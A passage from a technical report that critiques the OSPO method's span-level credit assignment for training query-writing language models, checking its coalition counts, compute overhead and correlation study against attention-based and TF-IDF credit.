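| Myerson value | 0.5483 | 0.2233 | 0.0483 | 0.8200 | no | symmetry, null player |

All four rules rank the phrases in the same order, and no phrase's credit differs by more than 0.044 between rules. They agree closely because the joint effects in this query are small. The Myerson value restores the total in OSPO without using any gapped text, but whether it improves on OSPO depends on how well the scores of separate pieces predict the score of the pieces together.

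Adding the scores of the separate pieces predicts the score of a gapped query badly when the score has a ceiling. Suppose that "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding" each rank the right product first, and a useless filler phrase stands between them. Each useful phrase has an NDCG of 1, so the query without the filler gets a predicted score of 2, although NDCG cannot exceed 1. Adding the filler then appears to lower the score from 2 to 1. The Myerson credits are 2/3 for each useful phrase and −1/3 for the filler, so training would penalize a harmless phrase. The contiguous average gives 2/3, 0 and 2/3, which correctly gives the filler no credit but adds up to 4/3 instead of 1. Letting the query grow outwards from a single phrase gives 1/2, 0 and 1/2, the same as the Shapley value.

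The assumption is more reasonable for a scorer that adds up local evidence, such as one that counts how many required facts a text mentions, as long as no fact appears twice or is spread over distant sentences. Most reward models probably don't work this way.

A reward model can give the empty text a nonzero score, and adding the raw scores of separate pieces would count that baseline once for each piece. The analyst should instead add each piece's gain over the empty text. In the twelve-sentence example, the empty text scores −3.229, S0 to S4 score 4.776 and S6 to S11 score 2.510. The two runs therefore have gains of 8.005 and 5.739, and adding both to the empty text's score gives an implied score of 10.515 for the text without S5. The full text scores only 2.698, so the Myerson value would count a drop of 7.8 points against S5. The model probably never gives a score as high as 10.515, since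 Nath and colleagues put the upper end of its range at 10. One more call to the reward model, with S5 deleted, would replace the implied score with a measured one.

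## What the restriction saves in computation

In a text of N spans, a run of w consecutive spans can start at any of the first N − w + 1 spans. Suppose the analyst allows runs of up to w_max spans, and let W be the smaller of w_max and N. Adding up the runs of every width from 1 to W gives

number of runs = W(2N − W + 1) / 2

The analyst also scores the empty text, and the full text if it is too wide to be one of the runs. Eight phrases with no effective width limit have 36 runs, or 37 coalitions including the empty one, compared with 256 subsets. Fifty spans with w_max = 8 have 372 runs, or 373 coalitions including the empty one, compared with about 10¹⁵ subsets.

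The formula in Nath and colleagues leaves out the full text when it has more than w_max spans. Their worked example has N = 5 and w_max = 3, which gives five runs of one span, four of two and three of three. The empty text brings the total to 13, which they describe as "including the empty and full coalitions". But the full text has five spans, so it isn't among the 13, and the correct total is 14. Likewise, 373 should be 374. Their software seems to count correctly, because with w_max = 1 they report a mean of 10.2 coalitions for fashion queries that average 8.2 phrases, which is one for each phrase plus the empty and full texts.

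### When the growth is linear

Adding a span to the end of a text creates one new run for each permitted width, because every new run must end with that span. Once the text has at least w_max spans, each further span adds w_max coalitions, so the count grows linearly. In shorter texts, the Nth span adds N coalitions, so the total number of coalitions, N(N + 1)/2 + 1, grows quadratically.

Even where the count grows linearly with N, doubling N roughly doubles the count only when N is well above w_max. With w_max = 8, increasing N from 8 to 16 spans multiplies the count by 2.8, while increasing it from 50 to 100 multiplies the count by 2.1.

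Every count in the table includes the empty and full texts. The last column gives the number of scorings that PartitionExplainer's recursion needs on a tree that is as balanced as possible.

| Spans | All subsets | Contiguous, any width | Contiguous, up to 8 wide | Balanced tree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 256 | 37 | 37 | 44 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 79 | 70 | 108 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 137 | 102 | 172 |
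| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 1,276 | 374 | 1,836 |

Most of the fashion queries that Nath and colleagues built on data from the retailer H&M are too short to show the linear growth they describe for OSPO. The queries average 8.2 phrases, and 95% have no more than 12. The width limit hardly matters at this length. The mean number of coalitions is 39.2 with w_max = 8 and 40.5 with w_max = 16, so nearly all of the saving comes from requiring coalitions to be contiguous.

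The evidence for linear growth is that straight lines fit the counts at five width limits with an R² of at least 0.961, where 1 is a perfect fit. But a quadratic curve is also almost straight over such a short range. For texts of 4 to 12 phrases, the quadratic count N(N + 1)/2 + 1 fits a straight line with an R² of 0.98. At two of the five limits, 12 and 16, the count is quadratic for nearly every query in the data.

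Chen and colleagues had already obtained linear growth for long texts in 2018 with C-Shapley, which considers only runs that contain a given word and stay within k positions of it. Each word therefore needs on the order of k² scorings, and d words need on the order of k²d. Nearby words share many of these runs, so storing the scores reduces the number of scorings further. With k = 4, a word in the middle of a text belongs to 25 such runs. Fifty words would need up to 1,250 scorings if the analyst scored the runs separately for each word, but only 414 of the runs are distinct.

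### The comparison with SCAR

Nath and colleagues did not run SCAR, but they simulated how many coalitions it would score by building a binary tree over the phrases of each fashion query and counting the evaluations. SCAR needed a mean of 90.4 evaluations per query in this simulation, 2.3 times the 39.6 for OSPO with w_max = 8. They project that the ratio would rise to 3 at 15 phrases, 5 at 30 and 8 at 50.

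The simulated counts look too high. At eight phrases, a ratio of 2.3 implies about 85 scorings for SCAR, but a balanced tree needs 44. At 50 phrases, a balanced tree would need about five times as many scorings as OSPO, not eight times as many. The paper doesn't give enough detail to explain the difference. The trees are built with Ward linkage, a clustering method that doesn't guarantee balance, and unbalanced trees need more scorings. The simulation may also have counted some texts more than once.

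If SCAR's trees are close to balanced, OSPO saves little on queries of the length that Nath and colleagues studied. OSPO's count is then roughly N²/2 and SCAR's is roughly 2N²/3, so contiguity saves about a quarter at most. The width limit saves more on long texts, and it also removes every comparison between distant spans.

### A budget for scorings

To limit the computation for long responses, Nath and colleagues score at most M coalitions per response. If a response has M or fewer, they score them all. Otherwise they score the empty text, the full text, and M − 2 others drawn uniformly at random.

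Six of the eight combinations of width and budget reported for fashion queries triggered sampling in at most 1% of responses, and one of these, w_max = 8 with a budget of 96, never triggered it. The exceptions were w_max = 3 with a budget of 24 (39.3% of responses) and w_max = 6 with a budget of 32 (60.7%). The main runs with a 7-billion-parameter model used w_max = 8 and a budget of 64, which is not one of the eight combinations. At that width, a response with 12 phrases has 70 coalitions, more than the budget, so sampling would have affected at least one fashion query in twenty.

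Sampling removes a larger share of comparisons than of scores, because each marginal contribution requires two scores. A response of nine phrases with w_max = 6 has 41 coalitions. With a budget of 32, each coalition other than the empty and full texts has a 77% chance of being sampled, but a given pair of them has only a 59% chance of both being sampled. A comparison between one of these coalitions and the empty text depends on sampling only that coalition, so it is available 77% of the time. If the software skips incomplete comparisons, sampling gives a span's solo score slightly more weight than the formula does.

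Nath and colleagues write that the two combinations with frequent sampling also performed worse, and they blame noisier credits. Their results on ESCI, a dataset of Amazon shopping queries, don't support this. The two combinations reached an NDCG of 0.755 and 0.753. Of the six with little or no sampling, three scored higher (0.756 to 0.782) and three lower (0.595 to 0.718). The sampling rates come from the fashion data, so they may not apply to ESCI.

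Another experiment shows how much such results can vary by chance. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and w_max = 12, raising the budget from 128 to 256 lowered NDCG on fashion queries from 0.349 to 0.271. Nath and colleagues attribute the drop to exhaustive coverage, which they think makes the model overfit to irrelevant phrase subsets. But a response of up to 16 phrases has at most 128 coalitions at this width, so the smaller budget already covered every coalition for almost all responses. The two runs therefore followed nearly the same procedure, and the drop is more likely due to random variation between them.

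The published log for the twelve-sentence text follows some other rule. It lists only the empty text, the runs that start with S0 or end with S11, and the adjacent pairs. A random draw from the 79 contiguous coalitions would almost never produce this pattern, and some of the runs are wider than eight sentences. The pattern needs 3N − 3 scorings for N sentences, so the number grows linearly even without a width limit. However, it omits the solo scores of S1 to S10, which the contiguous average requires.

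### The 5.8% overhead

Scoring one coalition took 4.12 milliseconds on the fashion queries, of which 3.99 went to encoding the text and 0.13 to searching the product index. Scoring a whole response took 160 milliseconds on average, about as long as scoring 39 coalitions one after another. Nath and colleagues report this as an overhead of 5.8% relative to the "rollout time" of 2,749 milliseconds, the time the model takes to write.

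The rollout time is labeled "G=8", where G is the number of responses the model writes to each prompt. If the 2,749 milliseconds cover all eight responses, the scoring time must also cover all eight, which makes it 1,280 milliseconds, an overhead of about 47%. The 5.8% figure would be correct only if each response took 2,749 milliseconds, or 22 seconds for a group. Since software usually generates the responses in a group in parallel, 47% seems more likely.

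The total training time also points to a larger overhead. Nath and colleagues report that OSPO took about 1.6 times as long as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method it modifies, which gives every token of a response the same credit. An extra 5.8% on every step would lengthen the whole run by only 5.8%, however many steps there are, but they call the longer training time consistent with a 5.8% overhead per step "accumulated" over the pipeline.

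A 47% overhead on writing doesn't fully account for the slowdown either, because a training step also includes updating the model. An OSPO run took about 24 hours for 2,000 steps, or 43 seconds a step, which implies about 27 seconds for GRPO. The extra 16 seconds would be enough time to score 100 responses one after another. If the reported batch size of 16 refers to prompts, each step has 128 responses, and scoring could explain the whole slowdown. If it refers to responses, scoring takes less than 3 seconds, and most of the slowdown has another cause. Possible causes include phrase extraction and the OSPO models' reasoning, which was longer than the GRPO model's.

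Nath and colleagues argue that faster learning offsets the overhead. On fashion search, OSPO reached an NDCG of 0.85 in about 400 steps, while GRPO needed more than 800. Taking half as many steps, each 1.6 times as long, would save about a fifth of the training time. With an overhead of 5.8%, the saving would have been almost half. The overhead applies only to training, because the finished model writes queries without scoring any coalitions.

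At these speeds, computing exact Shapley values for an eight-phrase query, which requires scoring all 256 coalitions, would take about 1.05 seconds. A group of eight responses would take 8.4 seconds, three times the rollout time. That would slow training considerably, but scoring 200 finished queries would take only three and a half minutes, so Nath and colleagues had enough computation for the comparison they left out.

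### Reward models and judges

Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation becomes more noticeable with slower reward models, as in their experiment on shoppers' tastes, but they give no timings for it. For SCAR, Cao and colleagues report GPU hours for summarisation that work out to 0.4 seconds per summary with constituents as spans and 2.7 seconds with tokens. These figures include the time to write the summary and update the model.

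A full calculation for a 53-token summary, the length in that experiment, would need about 2,000 scorings even on a balanced tree. Finishing in 2.7 seconds would require scoring about 750 texts a second on one GPU, which suggests that the software capped the number of scorings. Cao and colleagues plot one run per method against GPU time. In those runs, the token version fell behind attention-based credit, while the constituent version reached higher rewards than the baselines.

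The number of calls rises by the same factor with any scorer. A group of eight responses with eight phrases each needs 8 scorings under GRPO and 288 under OSPO, not counting the empty text. If a large reward model takes 0.1 seconds per call, 288 consecutive calls take 29 seconds, more than ten times the rollout time in the fashion experiment. A judge model that takes 2 seconds per verdict would need almost ten minutes. Over 10,000 such groups, a developer who pays per verdict would pay for 2.88 million verdicts instead of 80,000.

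The scorer can shorten the wait by processing partial texts in batches, since all of them are known once the response is complete and no score depends on another. With 32 requests at a time, the judge's total time falls from ten minutes to 18 seconds, provided the service can handle that load without slowing down. Batching doesn't change the number of verdicts, so the bill stays the same.

For a reward model on the developer's own GPU, batching saves more time when a single text leaves more of the GPU idle. If a batch of 32 takes 0.4 seconds, the 29 seconds fall to 3.6. A large model that reads several hundred tokens per text may already keep the GPU busy, and then a batch of 32 takes nearly 32 times as long as one text. The search encoder is small and reads short phrases, so batching should work well for it and could probably make the 160 milliseconds per response much lower.

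The number of calls overstates how much text the reward model processes, because most runs are shorter than the full text. If eight phrases have equal length, the 36 runs contain 120 phrases in total, which is 15 times the full text. The prompt adds to this total if the model processes it again for every run. In the experiment on shoppers' tastes, prompts could be up to 900 tokens long and responses up to 800, so reprocessing the prompt could take more computation than processing the runs. Storing the model's internal state after the prompt avoids the repetition.

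Contiguous runs save more computation if the reward model reads from left to right and takes the score from its state at the last token. When such a model reads phrases 3 to 8, it passes the end of every shorter run that starts with phrase 3, so one reading can provide the scores of all six runs. Eight readings then replace 36, and they contain 36 phrases (4.5 times the full text) instead of 120. If the model expects an end-of-text marker, each run needs one extra token. Sharing a reading doesn't work for encoders that read in both directions, and a judge would still have to write a separate verdict for each run.

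## Testing the attributions against attention and word-frequency scores

Scoring dozens of partial texts is worthwhile only if methods that need less computation produce worse credits. Two alternatives need no partial texts. Attention-based credit divides the score according to weights that a reward model already computes, and TF-IDF divides it according to how rare the words are. Nath and colleagues compared both with OSPO's contiguous average on fashion queries, and they present the result as evidence that OSPO's credits reflect real contributions to retrieval.

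### Attention-based credit

Most language models and reward models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each token has a vector in each layer, and an attention step updates that vector with a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens available to that token. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel.

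Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn these weights into credits. A reward model computes its score from the vector at the last token, so they take the weights that the last token assigns in the last layer. They average the weights over the heads, drop those on the prompt, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. If α_i is the resulting weight on token i and r is the reward, then

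credit_i = α_i × r

Suppose a response consists of the tokens "slow", "but", "moving" and a full stop, and it receives a reward of 3. The table uses invented weights for two attention heads, with the rest of each head's attention on the prompt.

| Token | Head A | Head B | Average | Rescaled | Credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
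| moving | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| . | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 1.50 |

The credits add up to the reward, and a longer span's credit is the sum of its tokens' credits. The reward model computes the attention weights while it scores the text, so the credits need almost no extra computation. A better argument for attention is that the reward model scores only the complete text, which avoids the fragments that caused so much trouble in the twelve-sentence example.

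Chan and colleagues tested the credits indirectly by training language models with them. Their "uniform" baseline spreads the same reward evenly over the tokens, so any gain over it must come from the attention weights. On film reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with attention-based credit and 6.60 with uniform credit. The gap was much smaller for dialogue (6.55 against 6.44), and for summaries (9.18 against 9.03) it was within the margin of error. When the attention weights came from the language model that wrote the reviews instead of the reward model, they did only slightly better than uniform credit. The reward model's attention therefore seems to carry useful information about film reviews, but these results don't show that it does much for longer texts.

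### What the weights leave out

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the reward. In the example above, "slow" gets +0.25 although it is a complaint. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that a text with both good and bad parts tends to have a reward near zero, which keeps the wrong credits small. But this also makes the right credits small. If one sentence is excellent and another is terrible, an attribution method should give them large credits of opposite sign, which attention can't do.

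The shared sign also depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. If every reward were 4 lower, the example's reward would be −1 instead of 3. The credit of "moving" would fall from +1 to −0.33, and training would discourage the word instead of encouraging it. Subtracting the score of an empty text would remove this dependence and require scoring one more text, but all the credits would still share one sign.

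Cao and colleagues object to using the last layer's attention weights because, by that layer, each token's vector already contains information from other tokens, passed along by earlier layers. The vector at a full stop may summarise the sentence before it. A high weight on the full stop then shows where the information was held at the last layer, not which words it came from. In their film-review example, attention-based credit gives a large share of the reward to the final full stop and almost nothing to important earlier words.

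Even within the last layer, a token's contribution depends on more than its attention weight. The attention step multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token and adds up the products. If that vector is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing to the sum, however large its weight is. Attention-based credit ignores the vector, so it can violate the null player axiom by giving credit to a token that has no effect on the score.

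### Newer evidence on faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what influences the model's output. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights are faithful. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) summarises the opening exchange. Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights in text classifiers often had little effect on the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not fully rule out a role for attention in explanations. Both papers predate today's reward models, and most of the early evidence came from classifiers that read the whole text in both directions.

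The strongest recent evidence suggests that attention contains useful information but that a plain average across heads is a poor way to extract it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) studies which earlier tokens influence the text a language model generates. It cites earlier work in which attention was accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. In one of its examples, a model uses a report of an American football game to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One attention head puts high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads put high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report, so averaging all three would dilute the weights on the field goal lengths.

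Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each attention head. It deletes random sets of tokens from training examples, measures how the probability of the answer changes, and fits one coefficient per head to predict those changes. For a new text, it only needs to combine the attention weights using these coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that make many deletions for every text and is several times more efficient. AT2 works even where the plain average is quite inaccurate.

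AT2 attributes an answer's probability to the text before it, while the credits in this report divide a reward among parts of the answer. But the same approach could work for rewards. An analyst would score coalitions for a set of training texts, fit AT2's coefficients to those scores, and compute the credits for each new text in a single pass. Because the coefficients can be negative, the credits could be too. Attention would then be a way to predict coalition scores with little compute, instead of an alternative to them, though any errors the reward model makes on fragments would carry over into the fit.

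Dangal and Shakya tested whether giving tokens more attention changes what a model does. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. At the strongest setting, average short-distance attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models did not get better at retrieving information from the context. The larger Llama model showed preliminary signs of harm, and gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

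Other experiments in the same paper suggest that some of these tokens do matter. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing the same number of random content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information stored in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. That supports the objection about full stops only loosely, because the largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, each Llama model was tested with only two random seeds, and none was a reward model. Raising the attention on a whole class of words also doesn't show whether the original weights ranked individual words correctly.

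Some researchers try to correct attention weights using other information from the model. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. Weights that don't affect the output then get no credit. But the method sets negative gradients to zero, so it can't give negative credit either.

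Attention is not the only source of nearly free credit. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model's scoring step at every token instead of only at the last one. A token's credit is the score just after it minus the score just before it:

credit_t = r(prompt, tokens 1 to t) − r(prompt, tokens 1 to t − 1)

These are the marginal contributions in reading order. One pass through the text gives all of them. They can be negative, and they add up to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone. But unlike attention-based credit, they depend on the scores of unfinished texts. In the twelve-sentence example, this rule would give S5 a credit of −7.765.

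Li and colleagues also found that training with attention-based credit on a question-answering task gave worse results than ordinary training with one reward at the end. They suggest that the attention weights didn't capture the reward model's true credits. This is plausible, but the training result can't confirm it, because the training algorithm's settings could also explain the poor performance.

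### TF-IDF as a credit rule

TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Search engines used it long before neural networks to find the words that best distinguish one document from the rest. In a common version, the weight of word w in a text is

tf-idf(w) = (occurrences of w in the text) × ln(D / D_w)

where D is the number of documents in a collection and D_w is the number that contain w. A word that appears in every document gets ln(1) = 0.

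To use it for credit, the analyst adds up or averages the word weights in each phrase, then divides the score among the phrases in proportion to the results. Nath and colleagues don't say which version of the formula they used, which collection they counted words in, or how they combined words into phrases. The choice of how to combine words can matter a lot by itself. Suppose that out of 10,000 shopping queries, 500 contain "blue", 100 "midi", 1,000 "dress", 800 "summer", 200 "wedding", 2,000 "elegant" and 2,500 "style", and that no query repeats any of these words. The dress query's score of 0.82 then divides as follows.

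| Phrase | Credit from summed weights | Credit from averaged weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blue midi dress | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Summer wedding | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Elegant style | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Summing favours longer phrases, while averaging makes "summer wedding" almost equal to "blue midi dress".

Rare words are often informative in product search. For example, "midi" rules out far more dresses than "elegant" does. But a word can be rare without being useful. A misspelling that appears in only one of the 10,000 queries would get a weight of 9.2, twice that of "midi". The credits also can't reflect the search engine's behaviour, since replacing the engine would change the total being divided but not each word's share.

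### OSPO's correlation study

Nath and colleagues left attention-based credit out of their main experiments because it requires a reward model's attention weights and a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) shared with the language model. Instead, they compared the credits directly on 200 requests drawn at random from the fashion evaluation data. They had their OSPO-trained 7-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each request, then extracted the phrases. For each phrase, they computed the credit under each method and a *solo score*, the NDCG that the phrase earns when it is the whole query.

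They then used the Spearman correlation to measure how well each method's credits agree with the solo scores. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The study reports results for 1,312 phrases.

| Credit method | Spearman correlation with solo score | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| OSPO's contiguous average | 0.289 | below 0.0001 |
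| TF-IDF | 0.079 | 0.004 |
| Attention, from the encoder's summary token | 0.078 | 0.005 |
| Attention, from the last token | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| Random credit | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Equal credit | undefined | – |

Equal credit has no correlation because it doesn't rank the phrases. Nath and colleagues say OSPO's credits correlate 3.3 times as strongly with solo quality as attention does, but their figures, 0.289 for OSPO and 0.078 for attention, give a ratio of 3.7. Either ratio makes the result sound stronger than it is, because a correlation of 0.289 means that OSPO's credits and solo quality share only about 8% of their variance.

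### Credit that includes the solo score

The solo score is one of the quantities that OSPO averages. With NDCG, the empty query scores 0, so a phrase's solo score equals its marginal contribution to the empty coalition. In a query of n phrases with no effective width limit, the contiguous average is therefore

credit_j = (1/n) × [solo score of j + the other n − 1 marginal contributions of j]

Part of the correlation is guaranteed because the solo score is one of the n contributions averaged to give the credit. If all n contributions were independent random numbers with the same variance, their average would still have a correlation of 1/√n with the solo score. For eight phrases that is about 0.35, which is higher than the study's 0.289. The same calculation gives 0.289 if the other seven contributions are noise, each with 1.6 times the variance of the solo score. The study is therefore no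 evidence that the other seven eighths of the credit measure anything about a phrase's quality.

Real contributions aren't independent. A phrase that helps in one context will often help in others, which should raise the correlation above 0.35. But a phrase that is enough to find the product by itself adds nothing when neighbouring phrases are already enough to find it, which lowers the correlation. The published figure doesn't show how large each effect is.

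Nath and colleagues could remove the overlap without new searches by leaving the solo score out of the average. For the dress query, this would change the credits from 0.54, 0.267 and 0.04 to 0.51, 0.25 and 0.01. If these reduced credits still predicted solo scores better than attention does, the comparison would be much more convincing.

Correlation with each phrase's solo score is the wrong standard for judging attributions. A method that credits each phrase with its solo score would get a perfect correlation of 1, even though it counts the same reward twice when two phrases are interchangeable. Solo scores also give too little credit to a phrase that is useful only in combination. Suppose the word "blue" alone matches so many products that the target is not in the first 1,000 results, so the score is 0. "Dress" alone ranks the target seventh in its pool, for a score of 0.33, and "blue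 dress" ranks it first, for a score of 1. Adding "blue" to "dress" raises the score by 0.67, but the study treats "blue" as a phrase with no retrieval quality.

### Easy and hard queries

The study pools phrases from different queries, which adds a problem unrelated to how well a method ranks the phrases within a query. Consider two queries of two phrases each. In the easy query, the target ranks first with either phrase alone or with both, so all three scores are 1. In the hard query, the target ranks 31st in all three cases, so the scores are all 0.2. OSPO gives each easy phrase 0.5 and each hard phrase 0.1.

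Within each query, the two phrases are equally good and OSPO gives them equal credit, so there is no ranking to test. After pooling, the correlation between credit and solo score is 1 because phrases from the easy query have both higher credit and higher solo scores. Dividing each query's score equally between its phrases would produce the same correlation, since it would give the same credits of 0.5 and 0.1.

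Nath and colleagues evidently did not scale equal credit in this way, because its correlation would have been defined if they had. If they also left the attention and TF-IDF weights unscaled but measured OSPO's credits in units of NDCG, only OSPO's credits reflected how easy a query was. The original attention-based method multiplies the weights by the reward, so leaving out that step puts the method at a disadvantage. Multiplying each weight by its query's score would be a simple correction.

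OSPO divides each credit by the sum of the credits in the same response, so the update depends only on the relative sizes of credits within a response, not on differences between queries. The study should therefore compute a correlation within each response and average the results.

Pooling also exaggerates the statistical certainty. The p-values match what the standard formula gives for 1,312 independent observations, but the phrases are not independent. Phrases in one response share a target and appear in each other's coalitions, and the eight responses to a request also share a target and probably repeat many phrases. If the sample carried only as much information as 350 independent phrases, the p-value for TF-IDF would rise from 0.004 to about 0.14. OSPO's would stay below 0.0001, so its correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

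The study reports only a tenth as many phrases as expected. OSPO's fashion responses average 8.2 phrases, so 1,600 responses should contain about 13,120. The reported number is exactly what 160 average responses would contain, or 20 requests with eight responses each. This could be a coincidence, and Nath and colleagues may have removed duplicates or lost some phrases in processing, but they don't mention either. If the study did use only 20 requests, its results depend on only about 20 target products, and even OSPO's p-value would need to be rechecked.

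### Attention from a search encoder

The attention weights in the study came from SimCSE, the search engine's text encoder. Chan and colleagues designed their method for a reward model, which computes the reward from the prompt and the response together. But the search encoder processes the query without the target product, so its attention weights for "blue midi dress" would be the same whether the shopper had bought a blue dress or a grey coat. The solo score would probably be high for the blue dress and close to 0 for the grey coat.

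TF-IDF also can't use the target, whereas every score in OSPO's average depends on it. The study is good evidence that an encoder's attention is a poor guide to which phrases retrieve a particular product. It provides little evidence about attention-based credit in a reward model, and Nath and colleagues imply as much in their reason for leaving that method out of the main experiments.

The experiment on shoppers' tastes made a fairer comparison possible, because it uses a reward model whose attention weights could be added up for each sentence and compared with the coalition credits. The two models would not need to share a tokeniser, because the analyst only has to know which characters each token covers. The comparison would show whether the sentences whose removal changes the reward also have large attention weights.

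The results may also depend on the choice of responses, which all came from a model trained with OSPO's credits and the same search encoder. That training favours phrases with high OSPO credit, so the sample may contain fewer weak phrases than the model would have written before this training. It isn't clear which method this helps. Repeating the study on responses from the original model, or from one trained with equal credit, would show whether the choice matters.

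### Deleting spans from the full text

A more direct test removes the spans with the most credit and measures how far the score falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this the top-k drop, where k is the number of pieces removed. They apply it to the log probability of a generated answer, but it works for any score:

top-k drop = v(all spans) − v(all spans except the k with the most credit)

An attribution is better if removing the spans it credits most lowers the score more. In the dress query, removing "blue midi dress" lowers the score by 0.47, and removing "summer wedding" as well lowers it by 0.72. Chen and colleagues tested C-Shapley similarly by masking the words with the most credit.

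The test should use several values of k. For the two interchangeable blue-dress phrases, the drop is 0 for k = 1 and 0.6 for k = 2, so a test with only k = 1 would miss their contribution. Testing only single deletions would also favour leave-one-out by construction, just as the solo score favours OSPO.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the linear datamodeling score, which covers many deletions at once. The analyst draws random coalitions, predicts each one's score by adding up the credits of the spans it keeps, and computes the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual scores. For the Shapley values, the correlation across all eight coalitions of the dress query is 0.98. The only error in the predicted ranking is that it places the full query above the coalition of "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding".

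Dividing the score equally among the three phrases still gets 0.83 on this test, because larger coalitions tend to score higher and equal credit predicts this. A method can therefore score well without any information about individual phrases. Comparing only coalitions of the same size solves this, since equal credit then makes the same prediction for all of them. The summed TF-IDF credits from the invented word counts also get 0.98, which shows only that a three-phrase query is too small for the test. A real comparison would need hundreds of longer queries.

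Deletion tests, like coalition methods, rely on how the scorer responds to incomplete text. If odd endings strongly affect a reward model's score, credits that capture this effect will pass the test, even though a reader would find them misleading. Attention-based credit might fail because it doesn't capture the effect. Rewording a span or replacing it with a neutral one, as suggested for S5, would be a useful second check because the text stays complete.

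### Scores with known contributions

If the analyst writes the rule for an artificial scorer, they can calculate the correct Shapley values from it. For example, a scorer could give 2 points for "linen", take away 1 point for "sporty", and add 1 point if a text contains both "noise" and "cancelling". The correct credits are then +2 for "linen", −1 for "sporty", and +½ each for "noise" and "cancelling".

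Such a test can target a known weakness of the contiguous average. Placing "noise" first and "cancelling" last in a text of eight spans would show how little of the words' joint effect the average includes when they are far apart. The correlation study could not have detected this error, because both words have a solo score of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva used the same approach for tabular models, building small functions whose relevant features they could work out exactly.

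A hand-written rule has no attention weights, so to test attention-based credit, the analyst could train a small reward model on texts labeled with the rule and check that the model has learned the rule accurately. The analyst could then compare the model's attention weights with the known contributions. "Sporty" would be a particularly useful case, because attention can't give it negative credit in a text with a positive reward.

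Dangal and Shakya plant four invented facts with made-up names in ordinary text and check whether the model ranks the right name above the other three, which random guessing would do about a quarter of the time. They test memory rather than credit, but their design shows how to place a sentence in realistic text so that an answer depends on it. An attribution method should then give that sentence most of the credit and the other three facts little or none.

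Artificial tests may be too easy, so failing one is more informative than passing it. Real reward models combine many weak cues, and a method that recovers a rule about four words might still fail on a judgement about tone.

### Human labels and exact values

People can also mark which spans make a text better or worse. Cao and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues that used human feedback on individual parts of a response for training. An analyst could also use such feedback to check whether the credits have the right sign and whether the spans that people praised rank highest.

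However, a faithful attribution can disagree with human labels. If a reward model rewards the wrong things, a faithful attribution of its score should credit the wrong spans. Human labels are therefore most useful alongside a deletion test. If the credits predict the effect of deletions but disagree with the labels, the reward model is probably at fault. If they fail both tests, the problem is more likely to be the attribution method.

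Exact Shapley values are the natural standard for testing a method meant to approximate them. At OSPO's scoring speed, calculating them takes about one second for an eight-phrase query, so 1,600 such queries would take 28 minutes. A twelve-phrase query takes 17 seconds, but the analyst could limit the test to responses with ten phrases or fewer.

With the exact values, the analyst could measure each method's average error, how often it gets the sign wrong, and how well it ranks the phrases within a response. The analyst could also use the same scores to compute Owen values for any tree, which would allow the direct comparison with SCAR's approach that Nath and colleagues did not make. The same measures could be used to evaluate attention and TF-IDF weights, multiplied by the query's score.

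This test assumes that partial queries with gaps have meaningful scores, which Nath and colleagues doubt. A large gap between the contiguous average and the Shapley value could mean that OSPO misses real interactions between distant phrases, or that the search engine handles gapped queries badly. Comparing each method's predictions with the effects of deletions from real, complete queries would help distinguish these explanations, since an editor or a shopper might make those deletions.

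## Using span credit to train the model

Comparing a set of credits with exact Shapley values would show how accurate the credits are. To train the model, an algorithm must also convert the credits into changes to the model, and it can do this badly even when the credits are perfect. SCAR gives each span its credit as a reward. OSPO multiplies each span's share of the credit by the advantage of the whole response, which measures how much better the response scored than others to the same prompt.

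### SCAR's reward at the end of each span

SCAR trains with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come at any point in a text. A token's advantage is roughly the reward that follows it minus the critic's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In ordinary training, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. Cao and colleagues pay each span's credit at the span's own last token and mix it with the ordinary reward:

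reward_t = penalty_t + α × credit_t + (1 − α) × final_t

The term credit_t is the credit of the span that ends at token t, or zero if no span ends there. The term final_t is the score of the whole response at the last token and zero at every other token. The penalty, which ordinary training also includes, discourages the model from drifting far from its starting behaviour. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 replaces the final score with the span credits.

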